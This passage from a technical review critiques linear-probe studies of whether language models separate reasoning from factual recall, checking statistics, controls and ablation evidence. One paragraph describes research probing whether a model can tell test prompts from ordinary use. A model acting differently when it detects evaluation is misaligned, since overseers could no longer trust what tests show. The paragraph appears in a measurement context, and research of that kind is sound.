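Nabi gives the accuracy as 0.9975 ± 0.0050. These are exactly the mean and standard deviation of four perfect folds and one fold with 79 of 80 correct, so each method made a single error. The AUROC was still perfect, so all the reasoning questions scored above all the recall questions in every fold, and the error came from where the threshold was set. At layer 18, recall questions averaged −19.73 and reasoning questions 19.73. Nabi also reports a tiny overlap of 0.0675 between the two groups, but this can arise from pooling scores across folds, since each fold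 has its own direction and mean.

One error in 400 doesn't mean that the true error rate is 0.25%. The upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which one would see so few errors only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{400}+400\,p\,(1-p)^{399}=0.025$$

The solution is $p$ = 1.4%. In the Gaussian model used earlier, that error rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999, so the last digits of "1.0000" are more precise than the data allow.

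The calculation also treats the layer as fixed in advance, whereas Nabi reports the best of 28 layers. Replacing 0.025 with 0.025/28, to allow for 28 unrelated attempts, raises the bound to 2.3%. Neighbouring layers are closely related and many of them score almost perfectly, so a fair bound lies between the original figure and 2.3%. These bounds apply only to new questions selected in the same way from the same four datasets.

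The test produced too few errors to rank the methods. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at most one error on 400 questions about 94% of the time. One with a true error rate of 1% would still do so 9% of the time, and more often if the researcher could pick the best of several layers.

Two classifiers' scores can differ widely when the task is hard enough. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorted texts into ten emotions and found that a classifier based only on class averages scored 52.1%, while a full probe scored 63.6%. On an easier version, both might have scored 100%.

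Both methods also fall slightly short of a perfect AUROC at Nabi's own first layer, where the difference-in-means direction scores about 0.992 and the probe-weight direction about 0.994. With 200 questions in each class, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.0045, so this comparison doesn't distinguish the methods either.

### How closely the two directions agree

Nabi also computed both directions at every layer and measured the cosine between them. It starts at about 0.99 in layer 1, reaches its minimum near layer 15, and rises to 0.85–0.89 in the later layers, with an average of 0.85. The paper gives the minimum as about 0.73 in one place and above 0.75 in another.

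These cosines are high for a space with 1,024 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. But a cosine of 0.73 still means an angle of 43 degrees, and nearly half (0.47) of the probe direction's squared length is orthogonal to the difference in means.

Nabi argues that this agreement is stronger evidence of a low-dimensional structure than either direction's accuracy, because one direction comes from averages and the other from optimisation. The two procedures are less independent than that suggests. They use the same activations and labels, and when logistic regression starts from a constant guess, its first step is along the difference in means. A strong penalty on large weights would keep the fitted direction close to that difference.

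More importantly, the cosine doesn't count features. In the earlier example with two equally noisy features, the best linear direction and the difference in means were identical, so their cosine was 1. When the second feature was five times as noisy as the first, the best direction was (25, 1) and the difference in means was (1, 1), which gives

$$\frac{25+1}{\sqrt{25^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=0.73$$

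Both examples have two features, so the whole range of cosines in Qwen3-0.6B, from 0.73 to 0.99, is compatible with two features whose noise differs more in some layers than in others.

The middle layers are the study's best evidence against a unique direction. The cosine between the two directions is lowest there, yet both have an AUROC at or near 1.0. Different directions can both score this high when the classes are far apart. For example, if the class averages are 8 standard deviations apart and the scatter is equal in all directions, a direction at a cosine of 0.73 to the difference in means has an AUROC of $\Phi(0.73\times 8/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.99998. No test on 400 questions could distinguish it from the best direction.

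In other work, the two methods disagree for a different reason. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in a Llama model, and 0.98 and 0.80 in a Qwen model. The cosine is lowest for the classes that overlap most, where logistic regression gains accuracy by choosing a different direction from the difference in means. In Nabi's data, the cosine is lowest where the classes hardly overlap, so the probe had little accuracy to gain from a different direction.

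Some of the disagreement may be noise, since probe weights tend to reproduce less well than difference in means. In a second model from *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, the agreement between two halves of the English data was 0.877 for difference in means and 0.676 for probe weights. If probe weights in Qwen3-0.6B are equally unstable, a cosine of 0.73 between the two methods could be about as high as we can expect. Fitting each direction twice, on separate halves of the 400 questions, would provide a baseline for that cosine.

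Jiang's probes could still recover a label after many directions were deleted, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same when the label is a text's language. Deleting an estimated 10-dimensional language subspace lowered the accuracy of probes trained beforehand to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three model families. Probes trained after the deletion stayed above 99.7%, so it evidently had not made the class means equal.

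That result rules out a unique readable direction for language in those models, but it doesn't show that language consists of many separate features. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out that a single underlying quantity can be predicted from many coordinates if the model mixes it into all of them. A direction that separates reasoning from recall may therefore not be the only one, and a second could reflect the same feature as the first.

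### Would a second feature have shown up?

Nabi argues for a single dimension by assuming that the full probe would do better if length, topic and task format each had its own direction.

Only the comparison with difference in means can test this, and it has very little power here.

The study's own control experiments provide a good example. Prompt length and word frequencies are different properties, and both predict the label. Under the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.6645 means that length separates the class averages by 0.60 standard deviations, and an AUROC of 0.9911 means that word frequencies separate them by 3.35. If the two vary independently within each class, the best combination has a separation of

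$$\sqrt{0.60^2+3.35^2}=3.40$$

which gives an AUROC of 0.9920. Two properties are at work, but using both raises the AUROC by only 0.0009. By Nabi's reasoning, one would conclude that there was a single feature.

Two equally strong features would also be hard to distinguish from one. If one feature alone had an error rate of 0.5%, adding a second, independent one would lower the rate to about 0.01%. But on 400 questions, the first feature alone would make only two errors on average, and no more than one about 41% of the time, so the table would often show little or no difference between using one feature and using both.

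Nabi limits the conclusion to "effective" dimensionality for classifying this dataset. The evidence supports that conclusion if it means only that one projection is enough to sort these 400 questions.

Nabi also cites the match with difference in means against the concern that the full probe succeeds by exploiting accidental patterns in the training data. That is reasonable, because no optimiser tuned the difference in means to fit individual questions, and it did just as well as the full probe on held-out ones.

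With four datasets, one could also fit the direction on one pair and test it on the other, but Nabi explicitly leaves transfer between tasks out of the study.

### How much of the result is vocabulary

The activations contain information that the word-frequency classifier missed. The difference-in-means direction made only one error, so it must have correctly classified at least 15 of the 16 questions that the classifier got wrong. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 3,000 trials.

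Nabi concludes that the activations carry "strictly more separating information" than surface word statistics, but the extra information need not be about reasoning. The TF-IDF classifier is trained on only 320 questions, so it cannot use a word that first appears in the test fold. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on far more text, and its activations may well reflect that such a word names a fruit someone could count or a film someone could direct. A direction that detected topic could therefore also beat TF-IDF.

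TF-IDF can improve with more training text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), its AUROC for detecting toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,082. Nabi had about 97,000 unused questions after deduplication. Training the word-frequency classifier on those and testing it on the same 400 would be a fairer comparison, and I expect it would close part of the gap.

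The same paper shows more clearly that activations can capture information word counts miss when the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Word counts (TF-IDF) had an AUROC of 0.83 on this task, and a score based on activations reached 0.97. Phrases such as "not bad" explain the difference, because their meaning depends on how the words combine. For reasoning and recall, word counts already reach 0.991, so activations could improve on them only slightly.

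It isn't surprising that word counts do so well, since seven of PopQA's 16 templates begin with "Who" and none asks "how many". Nabi acknowledges the problem and suggests matching the two classes on TF-IDF scores as well as length. Under the Gaussian model, the two classes' scores overlap by only about 9%, so matching within the 400 questions would leave roughly 40. That test would have the same problem as the 20-question version, and a researcher would have to go back to the full pool to find enough matches.

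### Near-perfect separation after one layer

The results by layer also suggest that the two directions separate the questions by vocabulary. After one layer, their AUROCs are already about 0.992 and 0.994, slightly above the 0.991 of TF-IDF.

The architecture helps explain this. If the template ends every prompt with the same token, the vector at that position starts out identical for every question. Anything it contains about the question after layer 1 must have arrived through one round of attention. Each attention head adds a weighted average of vectors that depend only on individual tokens. Projecting a head's contribution onto a direction $\hat d$ gives

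$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(\hat d\cdot V e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the initial vector of token $j$, $V$ is a fixed matrix and $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight. Every token contributes a score of its own, much as every word does in a linear classifier based on word frequencies. Qwen3-0.6B has 16 attention heads per layer, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the MLP that follows can combine their outputs in nonlinear ways. So the first layer can do somewhat more than count words, but it has little opportunity to work out what a question requires.

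Nabi likewise suggests that the early layers reflect surface form. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading, since it finds that linear probes identify the input token most easily in the earliest layers. In the emotion study, a probe on the initial token vectors scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF at 54.6%. A probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%, so deeper layers clearly added something there. In Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROC can rise by only 0.008 after the first layer. That rise may reflect deeper processing of the question, but it is a very small part of the separation.

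### Questions with misleading wording

A harder test can show how much a probe depends on wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish requests that need only a fact from requests that need some processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison. In two of their examples, naming the element with the symbol Fe needs only a fact, while finding the total number of stamps in several books needs processing.

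Half of their 1,600 training questions came from a collection based on benchmarks, including TriviaQA and GSM8K. GPT-5-mini wrote the other half in sets that shared a scenario, so every scenario included both kinds of request. The researchers chose the layer using separate validation questions, which avoids the selection problem in Nabi's table. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe at layer 7 of 32 classified 97.3% of 920 test questions correctly. A probe at layer 1 already reached 92.5% on the validation questions.

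Choo and colleagues then tested 70 questions whose wording suggested the wrong answer. The probe's accuracy fell to 67%. TF-IDF scored 44%, and a classifier based on sentence embeddings, which summarise the meaning of a whole text, scored 56%. The probe therefore picked up something that word counts did not. But if guessing scores about 50%, the misleading wording removed nearly two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing.

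The 67% is based on 70 questions, so it is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and language models wrote and screened the questions. Still, the 30-point drop is far too large to be noise. Nabi's direction has not been tested in a comparable way, which would require both trivia questions full of numbers and calculation questions phrased like trivia.

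## Whether probes detect task format instead of reasoning

Nabi labelled every question by its source dataset, as did Hong and colleagues except for questions in MMLU-Pro. With these labels, a probe that detects datasets scores as well as one that detects reasoning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested for this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (June 2026). They make a strong case that the usual design can't distinguish these two kinds of probe. They also claim that format explains the whole separation, but this doesn't follow, because their main test would have given the same result in a model that represented kinds of reasoning perfectly.

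### Three benchmarks, three kinds of reasoning

The study compares deduction (working out what must follow from given statements), induction (generalising from observed patterns) and abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations), but has no recall questions. It is relevant to the comparison of reasoning with recall only by analogy, because both comparisons use a different dataset for each class.

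Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode switched off, on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 represents deduction and has a passage followed by four options. ARC-Challenge represents induction and has science questions with four options. αNLI represents abduction and has two hypotheses to explain a pair of observations. The model answered 86% of the questions correctly.

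The researchers trained a three-class linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. Its held-out accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A probe trained to name the source dataset necessarily scored 100% there too, because "deduction" and "LogiQA" are two names for the same 250 questions.

The labels are only rough, because a model can probably answer many ARC questions from stored facts, without generalising. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes a similar problem in MMLU, where some questions about logical fallacies only test whether the model remembers a fallacy's name.

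Sahoo and colleagues argue that labeling questions by source, though rough, strengthens their case. A probe that tracked the true kind of reasoning would disagree with the labels on some questions, but theirs agreed on all of them. This is a good argument that the probe relies on the source. But a probe trained on source labels will use whatever predicts the source best, so its perfect score doesn't show whether the activations also encode the kind of reasoning.

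### Removing the source removes the label

To test whether probes still worked once format was removed, the researchers recorded each question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression to predict the activation $h_i$ from these features, then trained new probes on the residual, $r_i = h_i - \hat h_i$. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that "no reasoning-specific geometry remains".

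The source feature makes this result inevitable. Ordinary regression on a set of categories makes the residuals average to zero within each category:

$$\frac{1}{250}\sum_{i \in k} r_i = 0 \quad \text{for each source } k$$

Each source is also a class, so all three classes have the same mean. By the erasure theorem, no linear probe can then beat a constant guess. Ridge regression shrinks its coefficients slightly, so a small part of the original difference remains, about 1/251 (0.4%) with a penalty of 1, a common default.

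Suppose one entry of the activation were exactly 1 for deduction, 0 for induction and −1 for abduction, and Qwen3-14B used this entry to decide how to reason. The source would predict the entry perfectly, so its residual would be 0 for every question and the probe would fall to chance. The same would happen if the entry only recorded the style of the passage. We therefore can't use the drop to 33.5% to decide whether the probe detected the type of reasoning or only the style of the passage.

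Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, saying that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the option count and response length in future work. One of their results already indicates how that would turn out. The probe remained nearly perfect when they used only LogiQA and ARC. All 500 of those questions have four options, so the option count can't explain the separation, and response length would have to explain all of it.

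Response length is also a questionable feature to treat as format. The model generates its response after computing the activation, and the response may be longer because the question needs more reasoning. Removing the effect of length could therefore remove some of the difference between reasoning and recall that the researchers were looking for.

"Format" in their conclusion therefore means everything that differs between the benchmarks, including vocabulary, subject, difficulty and possibly the kind of reasoning.

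The same regression would reduce a linear probe to chance accuracy on Nabi's 400 questions, because each of the four datasets belongs to only one class. It would have no effect on Hong and colleagues' MMLU-Pro questions, because both classes come from the same benchmark.

The number of options and the style of a passage are visible in the text, so a probe that used them should succeed in the early layers. Nabi's directions did so after a single layer, but in Qwen3-14B accuracy started near chance and rose steadily through the layers. The probe may have relied on something the model needed many layers to compute, though the study doesn't examine this.

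### The figure for option count

Sahoo and colleagues also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This looks like a mistake. Every question with two options is an αNLI question, so the classifier should get all 250 of those right. If it calls every question with four options deduction, it gets another 250 right out of 500. That makes

$$\frac{250+250}{750}=66.7\%$$

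A classifier that ignores its input would score 33.3%. The 33.3% score could have arisen if the code recorded the same number of options for every question, but that is a guess. The researchers released their code, so this should be easy to check.

The correct figure would help their argument, because it would mean that one obvious feature of the format takes a classifier halfway from chance to a perfect score. The residual analysis would not change, since the source already determines the number of options.

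Even 66.7% would be a weak baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing the probe with both random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences. Sahoo and colleagues report no classifier trained on the text itself, such as Nabi's word-frequency test.

### Written reasoning and random directions

Two further experiments test whether the model behaves differently for different kinds of reasoning. In one, the researchers wrote a description of each kind, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion. They used the model's last layer to turn the descriptions and the model's written answers into vectors, and assigned each answer to the closest description. This description matched the intended kind of reasoning 42.5% of the time, which they take as a sign that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

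The 42.5% agreement is low but above the 33.3% expected by chance. If the test covered all 750 questions, the standard error at chance is 1.7 percentage points, so the difference is about five standard errors.

It is also unclear how well the method recognises the model's strategy. If the model always reasoned as intended, but the method recognised this in only 14% of answers and guessed on the rest, agreement would be 0.14 + 0.86/3, or about 43%. Running the method on answers that people had already sorted by strategy would measure how well it works. Without that check, low agreement is weak evidence of a uniform strategy.

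The other experiment steered the model on up to 15 questions that it had previously got wrong. The researchers added a vector pointing from the average activation for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives

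$$p=\frac{5+1}{20+1}=0.286$$

This control was missing from Hong and colleagues' steering experiments, but it is too small to rule out an effect. The percentages correspond to 6 correct answers out of 15 for the targeted direction and an average of 4.75 for the random ones. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction had to beat all of them to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If a random direction corrects each question with a probability of 0.317, the best of 20 has a 75% chance of getting at least 8 right. The targeted direction would then have needed at least 9, nearly twice the random average.

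The steering was also very strong. The researchers chose the largest strength that kept the model's output coherent on five test questions. When they added two vectors at once, every answer became incoherent, whether the vectors were targeted or random. Steering this strong might have hidden a subtle effect of the direction.

The score for random directions is informative in its own right. Meaningless vectors corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers, which shows why Hong and colleagues needed a random baseline for the 21% in their case study. (The two figures aren't directly comparable, because MMLU-Pro has ten options and these benchmarks have two or four.)

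### Changing the format on purpose

A researcher can write questions in which format and label vary separately, instead of subtracting format afterwards. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to study a different property, whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose.

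Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1,076 prompts of each kind with matched lengths. A language model then rewrote the chat messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, without changing the requests. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the test prompts written in a conversational style. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without a benchmark layout had almost no effect on the probe's classifications, so it had evidently learned to detect layout.

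This test is much better evidence than a residual analysis because the probe could have passed it. If the probe had tracked the prompts' purpose, it would still have classified the rewritten messages as ordinary use.

Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and recognised all the conversational test prompts. When a probe detects only format, training on different data can therefore produce one that separates the same prompts correctly, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the activations lack information about purpose.

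The new probe's success is less conclusive than it looks, because the probe could have learned which collections of text were labelled as tests without learning anything those collections share. The four combinations come from four collections, and a linear probe can fit any labelling of four points in general position. The held-out prompts came from the same four collections, so they could not rule this out. Testing the probe on a fifth collection would have shown whether it had learned something more general.

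In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) varied format much more widely, expressing 18 reasoning concepts, including modus ponens and greatest common divisors, in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. Three examples of each concept in each form made 324 texts. In five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, a text's form influenced its activation more than its concept did. The correlation between activation similarity and shared form peaked at 0.43 to 0.53, compared with 0.10 to 0.20 for shared concept.

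Yet probes trained to identify the concept in one format and tested on another scored 33 to 60% on average, where chance is 5.6%. A probe that detected only format could not have done this, so the activations in these models must contain some information that is shared across formats, as well as a lot of information about format itself.

The probe may be detecting something other than reasoning. Each example appears in all six forms, presumably with the same numbers, so a probe could recognise some examples by their content. Holding out whole examples as well as forms would prevent this. The study also has no recall questions, so it can't show whether reasoning in general has its own direction.

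Showing that a probe detects format doesn't settle whether its direction affects what the model does, because format can itself change the model's behavior. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) computed the difference between activations for prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon. The prompts used a placeholder, so this direction contained no information about any particular fact. Adding it to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations raised the model's accuracy at retrieving facts with a list-style prompt from 60.3% to 99.3%. A probe along this direction would detect punctuation and wording, but the direction also affects whether the model can retrieve a fact.

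### Holding the subject fixed

A different reply to Sahoo and colleagues is to compare recall and reasoning within one subject. In a 2026 abstract, Ramdan reports that a single direction separates them within subjects such as physics and geography, with AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.000. The work covers twelve models with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Ramdan also reports that, among wrong answers to MMLU questions, the same direction separates reasoning errors from factual errors with AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.951. The abstract doesn't describe the questions, labels or controls.

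Taking all the questions from one subject would remove only part of the problem. Even within physics, questions that need a calculation are more likely to contain numbers than questions that need a definition.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, controlled wording much more tightly. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B whether short arguments were valid. Given the rule "if the desk is cool, then it is pink", four arguments are possible:

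| Second statement | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |
| The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
| The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |

The property in the second statement and the word "not" each occur equally often in valid and invalid arguments, so only their combination reveals the answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera also included rules with a negated conclusion, used 14 families of wording, and replaced ordinary words with invented ones in half of the 10,720 arguments. Probes for validity became nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B, which separate word counts can't explain.

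The researchers then searched for the smallest subspace they could keep, replacing everything else with its average, without changing the models' answers. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Removing only those dimensions lowered accuracy on the arguments from 97–99% to about 50%, which is chance. This held for three families of wording left out of the search. Accuracy on MMLU and one-digit multiplication hardly changed.

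This direction probably represents the verdict on validity, not the single reasoning direction that other studies have looked for. Both classes require reasoning, and a yes-or-no verdict needs only one dimension. Removing the verdict would prevent a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it were intact. The verdict also seems to be specific to logic, since the model could still multiply without it. Hong and colleagues' scoring would count multiplication as reasoning, so removing a direction needed for all reasoning should have affected both.

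The study shows that even a carefully written set of questions can contain a flaw. An early version of a separate deduction test asked about categories such as "snick" and "plint". Every false statement used a category that hadn't appeared in the premises, so following the rule "answer true if the word appears above" gave the correct answer to all 800 questions without any deduction. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% after the researchers fixed it.

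### Questions matched word for word

None of these datasets compares recall with inference while holding the wording constant. Even a one-word difference between paired questions can reveal the label. In the earlier pair, which asked for the atomic number of oxygen and for twice that number, a probe could identify the inference question by detecting the word "twice".

Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that this is a serious problem. Merin wrote sets of maths questions that were identical except for one digit, then subtracted each set's average activation. In two versions of Qwen2.5 and two of Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times, probes identified the digit from the remaining activation at the prompt's last token far better than chance. In Ouro-1.4B, they also identified a colour word in an irrelevant sentence 99 to 100% of the time. Every word that Merin varied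 left such a trace. A probe that separated the two oxygen questions might therefore have detected only the word "twice".

The remedy is the one in Kean and Boix-Adsera's arguments: make the label depend on a combination of words. Take the prompt "Given France, name the national currency" and vary both the place and the request:

| | Name the national currency | Name the capital's river |
|---|---|---|
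| Given France | Recall: the euro | Inference: the capital is Paris, so the Seine |
| Given Paris | Inference: the country is France, so the euro | Recall: the Seine |

All four questions rely on the same small set of facts. Every word appears once in each class, so the total length is the same. The answers also match across classes, which matters because the model begins its answer at the last activation of the prompt. In GSM8K and PopQA, by contrast, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer will be a number or a name.

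Suppose that a probe scores the words separately, giving $F$ to "France", $P$ to "Paris", $c$ to the currency request and $r$ to the river request. The totals for the two classes are equal:

$$\underbrace{(F+c)+(P+r)}_{\text{recall}}=\underbrace{(P+c)+(F+r)}_{\text{inference}}$$

The classes therefore have the same mean for any information that the activation copies from individual words, and logistic regression on word counts can't beat a constant guess. To separate the classes, a probe has to use something the model computed from the place and the request together.

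This still might not be inference. In both inference questions, the place doesn't fit the request, since Paris has no national currency of its own and France is not a capital. A direction could detect that mismatch without registering that the question needs an extra step. This is why the test questions should come from entirely different templates. One might state that Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Cat, then ask whether Ann is older than Bea, which the text says, or older than Cat, which requires inference. Swapping the names and the order of the statements would make the wording equally common in both classes. A direction built from the geography questions can't separate these by detecting a mismatch between a place and a request. (Here "recall" means finding a fact in the prompt, so the test is slightly different from recalling a stored one.)

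The same places should not appear in both training and test questions either. *CG-Probes* (2026) applies this rule to patients' questions, pairing questions on the same topic and assigning each cluster of topics to only one part of the data. Forty countries, with four questions each in five wordings, would give 800 geography questions. A researcher could train on the 512 questions that cover 32 countries in four wordings, then test on the only 32 that cover the other eight countries in the fifth wording. Rotating the countries and wordings five times would produce 160 test questions. If these were independent, a probe that guessed would score 50%, give or take 4 points, but the uncertainty is larger because questions about the same country are related.

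The classes could still differ in difficulty, since a model will probably make more mistakes on the inference questions. Adding recall questions about obscure facts would help test for this. If those questions fell on the inference side, the direction would probably be tracking uncertainty.

Finally, a model may have seen "Paris" and "euro" together so often that it needs no intermediate step. Merin checked for such a step by having Qwen2.5-7B name the capital of the country where a given city is located, without mentioning the country. Merin then replaced the part of the activation that represented the country with the same part from another prompt. At one position, this produced the other prompt's answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random subspace did. At the last token of the prompt, probes could identify the country 92 to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards, but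 replacing that part of the activation there had no effect. The researcher could use a similar replacement to keep only the inference questions for which the model uses the intermediate fact.

The matched recall and inference questions could also test existing directions, such as one that separates GSM8K from PopQA. If both kinds of question had the same distribution of projections onto that direction, we could not conclude that it tracks inference in general.

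## Evidence from model components and weights

Researchers can also test whether recall and reasoning are separate inside a model by damaging part of it and measuring which tasks it does worse on. The strongest result would be a double dissociation, where one kind of damage impairs recall but not reasoning and another does the reverse. If researchers find only the first kind, recall may just be easier to disrupt.

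Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded the model's activity at the last token of 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, and looked for layers, attention heads and MLP neurons that responded differently to the two. They then disabled these components by zeroing or replacing their outputs:

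| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is the right kind of experiment, and it includes the random control that Hong and colleagues lacked. But with 30 prompts per class, a 15% drop is only four or five answers. If five answers changed and chance decided whether each became right or wrong, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. The 2% drops are less than one prompt, so the figures must be averages over several runs or measure something other than the share of correct answers. Fartale and colleagues don't say which, or whether they tested the ablations on new prompts.

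The reasoning and recall prompts also differ in obvious ways. Some of the reasoning prompts are puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which the model sees sentences in a language such as Chickasaw with their translations, works out the grammar and translates new sentences. The recall prompts are short factual questions. Other prompts come in pairs built from the same facts. Fartale and colleagues describe these pairs as equal in length, but in their example the recall question has 6 words and the reasoning question has 17. The recall question asks for the capital of France. The reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Because the reasoning question includes every fact needed to answer it, the pair also differs in whether the model has to remember anything.

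These differences may explain why so many components seemed specialised. Fartale and colleagues report task preferences in 74% of attention heads (239 for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 mixed) and in about a third of MLP neurons. They say recall heads focus narrowly on names, while reasoning heads attend broadly. One of their measures is attention entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention over more tokens. Its maximum for $n$ tokens is $\ln n$, or 2.3 for 10 tokens and 5.3 for 200. A head that always spread its attention evenly would therefore look like a reasoning head if the reasoning prompts were longer.

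Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a related problem in the same model. They measured activation sparsity (the share of an activation's entries that are close to zero) at the last token of questions from 24 benchmarks. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt made the benchmarks more alike in sparsity in the first four layers. The benchmarks' sparsity rankings before and after this change had a rank correlation of only 0.37. Sparsity in those layers did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without "Answer:". Fartale and colleagues also used sparsity at the last token, so some of their layer preferences may reflect how the prompts end.

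### Which layers matter for which task

Fartale and colleagues conclude that layers 0 to 6 mainly support recall and that layers 17 to 27 do most of the reasoning, but their table of consistently specialised layers doesn't support this. It lists 15 recall layers (3–6, 8–15, 17, 19 and 25) and only three reasoning layers (1, 2 and 18). Of layers 17 to 27, it lists one for reasoning and three for recall. The abstract also extends the pattern to the LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the researchers ran their experiments only on the Qwen model and mention the other two families as future work.

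Other papers better support the idea that reasoning depends on deeper layers. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reports this pattern across 15 models. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B sharply reduces performance on GSM8K.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, including versions with further training, and tested the models on maths and recall. Accuracy on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500 fell by 60 to 80% when they removed layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama. No layer was as critical for recall on TriviaQA, where the largest drops were 10 to 30%. Layer 23 is on neither of Fartale and colleagues'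 lists. Layer 1 is on their reasoning list, but Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen models can't write coherent text without it.

The larger drops on maths don't by themselves show that maths uses a different mechanism. If removing a layer leaves the model with an 80% chance of getting any one step right, accuracy falls by 20% on a one-step trivia question and by 67% on a five-step maths problem ($0.8^5 = 0.33$). Maths also seems fragile in general. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that GSM8K scores fell to zero after nearly every removal of a group of components from two models.

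The number of steps can't easily explain why maths accuracy collapses at particular layers. If layer 23 were equally important for every kind of step, TriviaQA accuracy should also drop most there. Nepal and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that some layers matter especially for maths. But they show only half of a double dissociation, because no layer was critical for recall but not for maths. They also don't show whether those layers matter for reasoning without numbers.

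### Splitting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also tested that kind of reasoning in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed parts of weight matrices that matter little to the model's average performance, rather than disabling whole layers or neurons.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If training has brought the weights $\theta$ close to a minimum of the loss $L$, a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a direction $u$ changes it by

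$$L(\theta+\epsilon u)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\,u^\top H u$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $u^\top H u$ is the curvature along $u$. (These directions are in the space of weights, not activations.) High curvature means that a small change to the weights does a lot of harm.

For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high along a few directions, but different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 0.1 and the second has a curvature of 2. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore delete much of what the model has memorised and spare what it uses across all texts.

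Computing $H$ for billions of weights is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it with a method called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, they collect the activations $x$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ of the loss with respect to its outputs. Let $u_i$ and $p_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of $gg^\top$, and let $v_j$ and $q_j$ be those of the average of $xx^\top$. Then

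$$W=\sum_{i,j}\,(u_i^\top W v_j)\;u_i v_j^\top$$

and the component for each pair $(i,j)$ has an approximate curvature of $p_i q_j$. The researchers keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest. If the eigenvalues were (4, 1) and (3, 1), the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first alone makes up 60% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three.

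They applied this edit to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, having chosen those layers and the 60% threshold mainly for how well they suppressed memorised text. The table gives scores in percent for a selection of tasks:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
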